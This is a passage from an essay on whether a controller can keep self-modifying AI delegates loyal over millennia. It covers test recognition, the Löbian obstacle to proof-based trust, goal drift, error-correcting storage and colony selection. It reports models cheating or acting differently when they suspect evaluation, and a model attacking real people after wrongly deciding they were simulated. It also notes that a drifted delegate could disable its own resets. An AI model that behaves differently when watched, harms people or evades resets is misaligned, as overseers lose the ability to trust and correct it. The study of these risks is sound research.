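Suppose a controller thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate is disloyal. Each test has a 5% chance of exposing a disloyal candidate that doesn't recognise it as a test, and a loyal candidate always passes. After 100 clean tests, the chance that the candidate is disloyal falls to about one in 1,500. Now suppose half of all disloyal candidates can recognise every test. The same 100 clean tests leave the chance at about one in 19, and a million more would hardly reduce it, because a disloyal candidate that has passed the first 100 can almost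 certainly recognise the tests. The controller would learn more by making its tests harder to recognise than by running more of them.

When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage research on AI safety. The institute found this encouraging but not sufficient, because it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Testers may also find it harder to detect such behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, since the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

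How a model behaves in a test depends heavily on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen studied AI agents at OpenAI that ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring improved its performance substantially, and naming the wrong purpose made it substantially worse.

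All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. So a test may make a delegate look less loyal than it is. A controller could look for such a gap by comparing simulations with real service on Mars, where the controller can still correct mistakes. But a delegate that serves well while it can be corrected may not do so at another star.

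A small experiment with an Anthropic model found a change in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and chose a change of wording that had looked especially revealing in earlier work. The result is still compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also told the model what the test measured.

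Testers can therefore estimate the effect of suspicion by running the same test with and without such a hint. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has published too few estimates of this kind. When the company inspected the internal states of a related model, Mythos 5.2, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Without knowing the direction, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

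Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the candidate suspects a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says about being in a simulation.

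The incident also suggests that heavy testing can make delegates less careful in real emergencies. The controller wants a candidate in a simulation to think the emergency might be real. But a governor that has been through thousands of simulated emergencies may treat a real one as another exercise, and take risks with a colony because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

### A billion modifications

Tests examine the candidate as it is now, but a delegate that has to keep improving itself for thousands of years will eventually be something else. Suppose each modification has a chance e of corrupting its goals, independently of the others. Its loyalty then survives n modifications with probability

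(1 − e)ⁿ

The table shows the result for a billion modifications. A single fast AI that modified itself about thirty times a second would reach that number in a year. A thousand colonies that each made one change a day would together reach it in about 2,700 years, and in that case the table gives the chance that all of them are still loyal.

| Chance of corruption per modification | Chance that loyalty survives a billion |
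|---|---|
| One in a million | effectively 0 |
| One in a hundred million | 0.005% |
| One in a billion | 37% |
| One in ten billion | 90% |
| One in a hundred billion | 99% |

Testing cannot establish corruption rates this low. To be 95% confident that a modification has less than a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of corrupting the delegate, testers would need to run about 300 billion tests without a failure, and then as many again for the next modification.

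The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that an AI should prove that changes to itself are correct before making them. In a reply that Tomasik quotes, he argues that without such proofs an AI is bound to go wrong at some point in a billion modifications, because each one carries a separate risk. He claims only that an AI that proves its changes has some chance of working if its designers get everything else right.

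He gives more detail in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post from 2013. A mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms are true, the billionth proof is as sound as the first, so the risk doesn't accumulate. He also thinks proof works better for software changes than for most other things, because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment.

The argument depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that a delegate checks every modification with the same program. The program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that will eventually let a corruption through, and otherwise it catches everything. The delegate then stays loyal with probability 99%, whether it modifies itself ten times or a billion. Yudkowsky wants proof to do this by replacing a billion small risks with one risk that the axioms or the proof checker are wrong.

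A controller with many colonies might not always want to replace independent risks with a shared one. If each of a thousand colonies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the controller should expect to lose about ten and will almost certainly keep most of the thousand. If all of them rely on the same proof checker, and it has a 1% chance of being flawed, the controller has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all of them. The expected loss is the same, but a single failure can end the singleton only if the colonies share a checker.

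A delegate can also reduce the total risk by modifying itself less often. If it modifies itself once a year, with a one-in-a-million risk of losing its loyalty each time, it has a 99.9% chance of staying loyal for a thousand years. This is realistic for a delegate with a routine job, but less so for one that has to keep up with a rival.

### The Löbian obstacle

Insisting on proof creates a difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analyze in the paper the post announces. They study "tiling" agents, which approve only successors that resemble them in goals and ways of deciding, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

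Suppose a maker, A, builds a successor, B. Each acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Before A switches B on, A has to prove that B will do only safe things.

A can easily prove that B will open an airlock only if B has found a proof in T that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening it really will be safe, A must also prove that if T proves opening the airlock is safe, then it is safe. Because A cannot foresee everything B will want to do, it must prove, using T, that whatever T proves about the safety of any possible action is true.

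A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out, even though A already relies on T for its own decisions. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. If A could prove the general principle that any action T proves safe is safe, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including venting the colony's air, and both agents would approve anything.

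Löb's proof assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P". It uses a self-referring sentence, L, which amounts to "if T proves L, then P", and goes as follows.

1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L amounts to.
2. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it proves L, by checking the proof.
3. Putting these together, if T proves L, then T proves P. T can itself establish this.
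4. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P. So T proves "if T proves L, then P".
5. But that is L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can verify that it has proved L. From step 4, it follows that T proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Both theorems apply to any system that can do basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, so they cover nearly any system an agent would use to reason about software.

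The result is odd because A has no reason to think that B is less reliable than itself. Even if B were an exact copy of A, or A itself after a trivial upgrade, A still could not approve B in general. An agent that requires proof must either refuse to delegate or find a way around the theorem.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is to give each successor weaker axioms. System T₂ consists of T₁ plus an axiom that everything provable in T₁ is true, and each later system adds the same kind of axiom about the one before it. A maker that reasons with T₁₀₀₀ can then approve a successor that reasons with T₉₉₉, which can approve one that reasons with T₉₉₈, and so on. The number of generations is finite, but the controller can make it as large as it likes at the start. A more serious limitation is that an agent can never approve another whose axioms are as strong as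 its own or stronger. Two colonies with the same axioms, for example, could not use this method to decide whether to trust each other.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to avoid the decline, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each is a construction of an endless line of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say these technical methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles.

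Too much trust in a successor can be as bad as too little. Suppose a delegate has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. The delegate could reason that its successor will act only if the button will eventually get pressed, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. If every generation reasons this way, nobody ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox, and any scheme that lets agents trust their successors has to avoid it.

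*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests another option, in which the new agent only proposes actions and supplies proofs, and the old one checks the proofs and decides whether to act. In a self-modifying machine, this would mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. A colony ship could carry a small, permanent verifier alongside a planner that improves itself freely. Nobody would have to trust the planner because the verifier would reject any plan without a valid proof.

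The verifier itself could never improve, and it could approve only what the planner can prove. Very little about a new star system can be proved. Yudkowsky points out that splitting an agent in this way fails when it has to reason with probabilities, because new evidence can show that an action that seemed probably safe is probably dangerous, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns.

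A successor is usually meant to be cleverer than its maker, which makes it harder to predict. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in 2015 under the name Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors cannot work out in detail what characters cleverer than themselves would do. They list it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* among the problems of designing highly reliable agents. Because the maker cannot check its successor's decisions one by one, it has to reason about how the successor makes them. A solution that relies on predicting the successor's every move is no use to a controller, because a controller that could do that would have little need for a successor.

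The logic can also be changed at a deeper level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three rules, which correspond roughly to steps 1, 2 and 6 above. The standard logics of knowledge and belief contain the same rules and become inconsistent if agents can form self-referring sentences. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this and are still reasonable models of human-like knowledge. Any such logic has to limit either the rules or the self-reference, so an agent using it could not draw some conclusions that seem obvious to us.

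### Trust without proof

An agent can escape this obstacle if it only needs to think its successor is probably reliable, rather than be certain of it, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this idea in *Understanding Trust* and sketched theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. This also covers a delegate's trust in its controller, since an obedient delegate has to trust the controller enough not to interfere when the controller corrects it.

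The agents in these theorems use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It assumes that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The agent can then do as well by choosing the right actions as it could by rewriting itself, so it never has a reason to prefer the rewrite.

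Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already made every decision never has to trust its later self. No real agent could plan that far ahead, especially one going to an unexplored star system. But an agent that decides each situation as it comes can act against its own interests. In their example, somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self probably pressed red, it will press red too and miss the $10, so an agent that decides this way would have a reason to modify itself.

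Their most realistic theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems do not arise. The agent only has to know that it will decide by the same rule later, not what it will do, so the theorem allows for a successor whose moves nobody can foresee. The theorem also needs strong assumptions about the modifications and the agent's knowledge. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and must not set off further modifications. Before the agent knows what its future choice is, it must know how good that choice will be, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

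They try to weaken that last assumption with logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A bettor with limited computing power must not be able to easily exploit these probabilities for unlimited gain. A delegate could use a similar method to be confident, though not certain, that its successor's calculations will lead to good results.

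The method does not yet fit their decision theory. A logical inductor, their name for an agent that uses it, can have almost arbitrary early beliefs, which is a serious fault if it is supposed to act on commitments it would have made at the start. At any moment it also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, all of them shorter than a full description of its own beliefs. Demski and colleagues sketch possible repairs and conjecture that some combination will yield a better theorem, though they expect it would still be "woefully unrealistic".

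Relying on probability also brings back the problem that made Yudkowsky want proof, which is that small risks add up over many successors. If each delegate is 99.9999% sure of its successor, and errors are independent, loyalty will almost certainly not survive a billion successions. Even an agent proven to have no wish to change itself can change by mistake. A controller that relies on probable trust therefore needs either far fewer generations or errors that are mostly shared between generations.

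A controller needs to trust a successor's goals as well as its reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses agents that are part of the world they act in. Such agents are therefore smaller than the world they have to model, and they consist of parts that others can alter. One problem the paper describes is robust delegation, in which an agent builds a more capable successor and wants it to serve the original agent's goals. The original agent has to describe those goals, and the successor may pursue the description in ways the original agent never intended.

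If the controller wants a good fuel supply but asks for "as many tonnes of fuel as possible", a clever colony may ship diluted fuel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody tries hard to maximise it. Even a perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle would not help, because every later generation would provably go on diluting the fuel.

### Whether learning systems allow proofs

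Critics doubt that proofs of this kind will ever apply to the AI systems people build. The AI researcher Mark Waser suspected in 2014 that a system cannot be both easy to prove things about and capable of unbounded learning. Tomasik agrees that this trade-off may exist. He expects advanced AI to come from messy neural networks that people often cannot interpret, and thinks that proving that updates to them are correct would be extremely difficult. An agent competing with others might also skip the proofs to improve faster.

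*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection. Any proof about what an agent will bring about in the world depends on assumptions about how likely various observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so the proof is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical estimate. This is a good reason to distrust a proof that a colony will remain peaceful, but a much weaker reason to distrust a proof that a particular upgrade leaves a particular file unchanged, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

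A reader of Yudkowsky's post doubted that the research would be relevant. The reader argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, including one that resembles the Chinese economy, so work on any single model would probably be wasted. Yudkowsky accepted that his model was very far from a realistic AI. In the post, he had compared the work to chess, where a method for playing perfectly with infinite computing power is a long way from a practical program, but someone who cannot describe even that method must be confused about the game. The comparison is a fair defence of the research, but a controller has little reason to expect a usable proof in time for its first launch. Demski and colleagues were still calling their theorems mathematical sketches twelve years later.

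A singleton can answer the critics better than a company could because, as the previous section described, an institution without rivals can forbid competing systems and take years to study a single design. Finnveden and colleagues think that if a singleton chose its systems partly for being easy to interpret, and spent heavily on analysing them, it would more likely than not end up with human-level AI it could understand in considerable depth. Tomasik's worry about haste also applies mainly to a world with several competing powers.

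But this reply supports inspection more than proof. If Waser is right, a design simple enough for proofs is also limited in what it can learn, and waiting longer doesn't remove that limit. A patient controller could still put the delegate's goals, and the code that guards them, in a small part that never learns, and prove that no upgrade can alter that part. The rest of the delegate would have to learn, and the controller could use only tests and inspection to judge whether it will do what the small part requires.

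## Keeping a delegate's goals unchanged over long periods

A delegate's goals can change in two ways. Damage can alter the stored record of them, or the delegate can learn something that changes what it wants while every part of it works as designed. Engineers have good methods for protecting the record against damage. Changes caused by learning are much harder to prevent, and the known remedies all make the delegate less useful.

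### Repetition and majority vote

The simplest protection against damage is to store several copies of everything and trust the majority. If each of three copies of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, because at least two copies have to fail. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to about one in a hundred million. Each further pair of copies divides that chance by at least 250, so it falls exponentially while the storage needed grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

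The machine also has to regularly overwrite any copy that differs from the majority with the majority's value. Otherwise, damage builds up until most copies are wrong and the vote is worthless.

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much storage this would take over very long periods. Lukas Finnveden, the paper's lead author, did the calculation for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) kept for a billion years. He assumed an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory, and a machine that resets every bit to the majority value once a day.

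With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of getting through a billion years without an error. With three copies, two have to fail on the same day, and the chance of that on any one day is

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²²

This is tiny, but a petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits and a billion years contains about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so roughly two million bits would still go wrong. With five copies, three have to fail on the same day, and the daily chance is

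10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

The chance of even one wrong bit in the whole petabyte, over the whole billion years, is then about one in ten thousand.

A fire could destroy all five copies if they were in one building, so Finnveden added four more sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and that somebody replaces the data within a day. The data is lost for good only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening in a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

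Replacement within a day also requires the sites to be in the same star system. Colonies light-years apart cannot repair each other that quickly, so each would need its own 25-fold storage.

Finnveden points out that only a few crucial files need this protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, so the burden is much lighter than if it applied to everything a colony stored. Engineers also have codes that are much more efficient than plain repetition. A similar method protects calculations. The machine splits a calculation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common result. The number of copies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the number of copies.

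### Errors that strike together

These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to the others more likely. They also depend on the error rate, which may be much higher than Finnveden assumed. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder and Pinheiro, 2009) measured memory errors in a large fleet of Google's servers over two and a half years. Its rates work out to about 40 to 110 times Finnveden's.

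| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits expected at Finnveden's rate | Wrong bits expected at the highest Google rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 million | 25 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 140 |
| 7 | practically 0 | less than 0.000001 |

Five copies are no longer enough at the higher rate, but seven are. Schroeder and Pinheiro also found that most of the errors came from faulty hardware rather than passing disturbances. This is more awkward, because a broken part keeps producing errors after every reset.

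Memory errors also come in bursts. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of records from a supercomputer in Barcelona. The machine had no more than 100 memory errors in most hours, but up to about 10,000 in a few. The study found no sign that cosmic rays, which would scatter errors fairly evenly, influenced them. The machine's built-in error correction still fixed 4.5 million errors and failed on only 71.

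A designer can protect against broken chips by storing copies of each bit on different chips. Faults that every machine shares are harder to guard against. In *Keeping Bits Safe*, David Rosenthal considers the much easier task of storing a petabyte for a century with a 50% chance that every bit survives. He points out that identical storage systems can share a software bug that damages the same data in every copy. In a test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, about one byte in 800 million was permanently corrupt within six months, although most of the storage systems used redundant disks.

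Rosenthal adds that nobody could check whether a system was good enough. Even if random decay were the only danger, a buyer who filled a thousand such systems with data and watched them for a year would expect only about five errors. A controller planning for a billion years would have to rely on its calculations instead of testing.

People are a further danger. LOCKSS, a system that libraries use to preserve digital documents, is designed on the view that human actions, deliberate or accidental, are the greatest threat to those documents. According to LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles*, a single administrator or program that controls all the copies endangers all of them at once, and fast automatic repair can overwrite good copies with a corrupted one. LOCKSS therefore keeps the copies at independent institutions that do not trust each other, and makes automatic repairs only when the institutions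 overwhelmingly agree.

A singleton that adopted this arrangement could no longer rewrite its delegates' goals on its own. This would protect the colonies from an enemy who captured the centre, but also stop the centre from correcting a mistake in the goals.

### Drift through learning

Error correction keeps stored data intact and makes programs run correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from running correctly. A delegate whose goals include keeping its settlers safe might, over a century, see a dozen accidents outside the settlement's dome and none inside, and gradually come to treat every trip outside as something to prevent. Its goal would have changed without a single bit being corrupted. Five copies with the same experience would probably all have learned the same lesson, so a majority vote would confirm the new goal.

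Finnveden thinks that if the delegate's goals are in a separate file that learning never changes, storing the file with enough redundancy would preserve them. But he and his co-authors mostly consider the harder case, in which the goals are spread through the whole mind. Tomasik considers an even harder case, in which an advanced AI is a society of interacting parts with no overall goal written down anywhere. Its behaviour would shift as some parts gained influence over others.

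Designers could build AI delegates without some of the causes of value drift in humans. People's values change when they are starving, as they age and when others pressure them, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that these tendencies exist because they were useful to our ancestors. An AI doesn't need them. But people also change their values when they learn new facts or hear new arguments, and a delegate that couldn't learn or consider new arguments would be of little use in an unexplored star system.

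Learning can even remove the concepts that define a goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its description of the world may no longer mention them. The agent has to translate its goal into the new terms before it can plan. An agent's ontology is its account of what the world contains, so de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

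De Blanc tested a translation method on a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. His program matches each new position to one or more old ones, choosing the match that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. It matched the ends to the ends and split the centre of the new corridor almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

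The method works less neatly for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left, the method would assign the new middle position about half the value of the old goal, and the fourth position the full value. It is unclear whether the programmer would agree. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and a colony's model of the world would be very large.

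A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same even if its understanding of physics changes. But then the agent could achieve its goal by tampering with its sensors. An agent that only had to keep a colony's thermometers at 20 degrees could heat the thermometers and let the settlers freeze.

A rule can be difficult to apply even when every word keeps its meaning. The founders of a colony may have forbidden killing. Two thousand years later, the colony runs short of power, so it pauses and stores a million digital minds with no plan to run them again. The founders never considered whether this counts as killing. The delegate has to decide how to extend their rule, and either answer could look like drift to somebody who expected the other.

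Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a delegate has drifted rather than just learned more. The delegate may want something that plainly contradicts a clearly stated goal. An earlier version of the delegate, after hearing an accurate summary of the current version's plans, may be confident that the current version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted anyone to break. Or the delegate's judgment may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

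### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to reset the delegate to a state that the controller has already tested. Suppose each day of learning has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the delegate's goals. After a thousand years without a reset, the chance that they have been corrupted is about 31%. If the controller resets the delegate every hundred days, the chance that its goals are corrupted at any given moment never exceeds 0.01%.

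Resets limit how long each episode of drift lasts, but they do not make drift less frequent, because the delegate still has 365,000 days on which something can go wrong. They also work only if the delegate cannot prevent them. A delegate that drifts on day 60 of a 100-day cycle has 40 days in which to disable the next reset.

The drawback is that the delegate loses its experience. A delegate that forgets everything every hundred days can run a mine, but it cannot spend ten years finding out why the settlers' crops keep failing. It could leave notes for its next self, but the notes might pass on the drift in its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes identifying the smallest change that gives a trusted system a particular skill, then testing the result. This would work for skills that somebody has already identified, but a new colony may need others.

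The controller can also give the same task to several copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 0.9%. But if there is also a 5% chance that an argument they all hear will corrupt every copy, the vote can't bring the risk below 5%.

This remedy requires five times the work, and it also overrules dissenters who are right. If one copy in five realises that the colony is mistreating some of its inhabitants, the other four will outvote it. A colony that decided everything this way could still make moral progress, but only when most of the copies changed their minds at about the same time.

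A third remedy is to use supervisors that have learned less than the delegate. Their goals are less likely to have drifted, because they have met fewer of the facts and arguments that might cause drift. Finnveden and colleagues expect that such supervisors could prevent catastrophes even if they could not judge whether every action was right. With good tools for inspecting the delegate's thinking, they might monitor only selected parts of it and notice that the delegate's goals had changed without seeing the argument that changed them.

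Ignorance makes these supervisors safer but worse at their job. A supervisor that knows nothing about immunity would probably veto vaccination with a weakened virus, because the procedure would look like a plan to infect healthy settlers. If the supervisor learned enough medicine to approve, it would lose some of the protection that its ignorance gave it. Tomasik raises a similar objection to keeping a human in charge of an AI's important decisions. Voters already struggle to judge policies in their own societies, and he doubts that a human could sensibly judge decisions about a galaxy-wide network of much faster minds.

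For the hardest cases, the institution could consult the stored judges described earlier, starting each from its original state. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends waking many copies of a judge for an important decision and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could then compare conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. If they agreed despite the different briefings, the order of the arguments probably didn't determine their conclusion.

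A judge from a thousand years ago may need to learn a great deal to understand the case, which exposes it to some of the same causes of drift. Whoever writes the summaries can also strongly influence the ruling. Finally, the judge's rulings may be a poor guide to what the same mind would do if it ran the colony. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four AI models the same conflicts between values, first as multiple-choice questions and then as tasks to carry out, and found strikingly different priorities in the two settings, though this may not hold for future systems.

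Old judges would also make moral progress difficult. Tomasik observes that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern gender equality and racial tolerance. If medieval Europe could have stored its judges and consulted them on every hard case, these changes might never have happened.

The most drastic remedy is to block inquiry that might change the institution's goals. If an argument repeatedly causes its AI systems to drift or disagree, the institution could train weak systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. It could settle any urgent dilemma with a safe but not especially good answer. It could go further and stop all philosophy, and then all technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values might survive indefinitely if nobody could examine it.

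This would mean giving up almost all moral progress. It may also be the only way to preserve some goals, since all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually behave in much the same way, according to Finnveden and colleagues. An institution that stopped technology too early could also be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and a colony that stopped it would have trouble with any problem its founders had not foreseen.

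Several of these remedies may harm the delegates. The ethical objection to testing copied minds also applies to resetting them. If a reset is anything like a death, a colony that resets a million delegates every week causes the equivalent of 52 million deaths a year. Finnveden and colleagues reply that designers might be able to build minds that resets do not harm, and that the methods are worth understanding anyway because unscrupulous people could use them. The second point is a good reason to study resets, but it does not justify their use by a controller that cares about its delegates.

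### Whether preserving goals is possible and worthwhile

Given these options, Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of their claims about storage, because they cannot show that they have identified every source. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to stop changing. They think distance is not a major obstacle, since each expedition could carry its own stable goals. A colony would then need its own tested states, supervisors and judges, and its own means of forcing a reset.

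Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is quite hard, though he allows that clever solutions may exist. Goals that have no single location are difficult to protect, and he points out that software is also much easier to change than a brain. Human values have stayed fairly similar in some respects partly because brains evolve slowly, so AI could make values drift faster unless there is a determined effort to prevent it.

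He also thinks it would be surprising if, out of all the creatures in billions of years of life, people alive this century happened to be the ones whose values lasted. This is a reason to doubt that our own values will survive, but it gives little reason to think that no later controller could preserve its goals. Tomasik himself compares a civilisation to a golf ball that rolls around at random for a long time but may eventually fall into a hole and stay there until something knocks it out. He and Finnveden's team are also partly answering different questions, since he asks what will probably happen and they ask what a determined institution could do.

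Formation Research, a group that studies the danger of bad values becoming permanent, accepts the claims about error correction and finds them alarming, because the same methods would preserve a tyrant's goals. It suggests introducing errors into such a system, or building it to restart or wear out at intervals so that others have a chance to take over. It admits that random errors would probably make the system worse at everything, including its useful work. A restart could also protect the system's original goals from drift, if the system comes back with those goals and nobody takes over in the meantime.

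In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether feasibility was the right question. He said it was already fairly clear to him that a civilisation could keep its values fixed if it accepted extreme sacrifices. If the only way to do so meant losing 99% of the universe's potential value, he thought this loss would matter more than whether it was possible.

Dai also doubted that refusing dangerous inquiry would work. He imagined a civilisation devoted to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an apparently convincing argument for a design that produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw widespread in the civilisation, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Dai did not see how anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked such arguments. The civilisation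 could instead commit to its existing design, but that design might already be flawed.

Finnveden replied that the filter could be unreasonably conservative, with most AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything that resembled ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. It might also fail. Dai pointed out that developing a technology often requires answering philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. An engineering proposal could easily include the argument about pleasure.

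Finnveden makes a good case that a singleton would have so many resources that using 25 times the storage for a few files would hardly matter. He also argues that a controller with modest wants could easily spare the resources to protect against drift, while one with unlimited wants would care intensely about it because most of the resources it hopes to use are still out in space.

But wealth does not make up for discoveries that a civilisation never makes. Suppose that a controller achieves only 1% of what it otherwise could if it fixes its goals, and nothing it values if they drift. If it wants as much as possible of something, it should allow free inquiry whenever its goals have more than a 1% chance of surviving it. A controller that only wants to enforce a ban on certain weapons would fix its goals instead, because it could still enforce the ban with 1% of that potential.

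## Whether competition among colonies favours those that deviate

A controller might keep its goals intact in all but one colony in a million. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast the exception spreads. If it founds new colonies at the same rate as the others, its descendants will still be one in a million colonies after any number of generations. If it founds 10% more in each generation, and its daughter colonies share its goals, its descendants will make up half of all colonies after about 145 generations.

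Natural selection acts on colonies whenever they differ, daughter colonies resemble their parents, and the differences affect how fast colonies spread. A colony that deviates by giving up building telescopes and using the materials for more ships could replace all the others without attacking any of them.

### The race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how colonists would behave after a long period of such selection. In his model, "seeds" fly between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands at an unclaimed oasis builds up machinery there and eventually launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because he sees no obvious way to enforce property rights in empty star systems against ships that travel at a large fraction of light speed. Colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how many seeds to launch,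 how far and fast to send them, and how well to protect them against dust and cosmic rays.

Hanson doesn't assume that colonists want to spread quickly. He assumes only that their values vary enough, that colonies can act on those values independently, and that the process has gone on for long enough. The colonists at the very front will then be those whose choices give the highest average speed, since everyone else has fallen behind. If x is the distance a seed flies and T is the time from one landing to the next, the colonists at the front are those who

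maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

where G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight. Hanson shows that at the front G is exactly 1.

To see why, suppose a seed flies 100 light-years at half light speed, and one seed in a thousand survives. A new colony has enough machinery to launch one seed, and this capacity doubles every ten years. If it waits 133 years, it can launch 10,000 seeds, of which ten survive. If it waits 100 years, it can launch about 1,000, of which one survives. But colonists who wait 100 years advance 100 light-years every 300 years instead of every 333, so they are about 110 light-years ahead after the others' tenth generation. A colony that launched even earlier would average less than one survivor, and its line would probably die out.

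Frontier colonists therefore put everything they have into launching seeds, nearly all of which are lost. They will also use a lot of resources to make seeds tougher. Hanson calculates that if the danger is the same in every light-year, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences use up what they can find to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This would be a disaster for a singleton that wanted the stars for telescopes, even if no colony ever attacked the centre.

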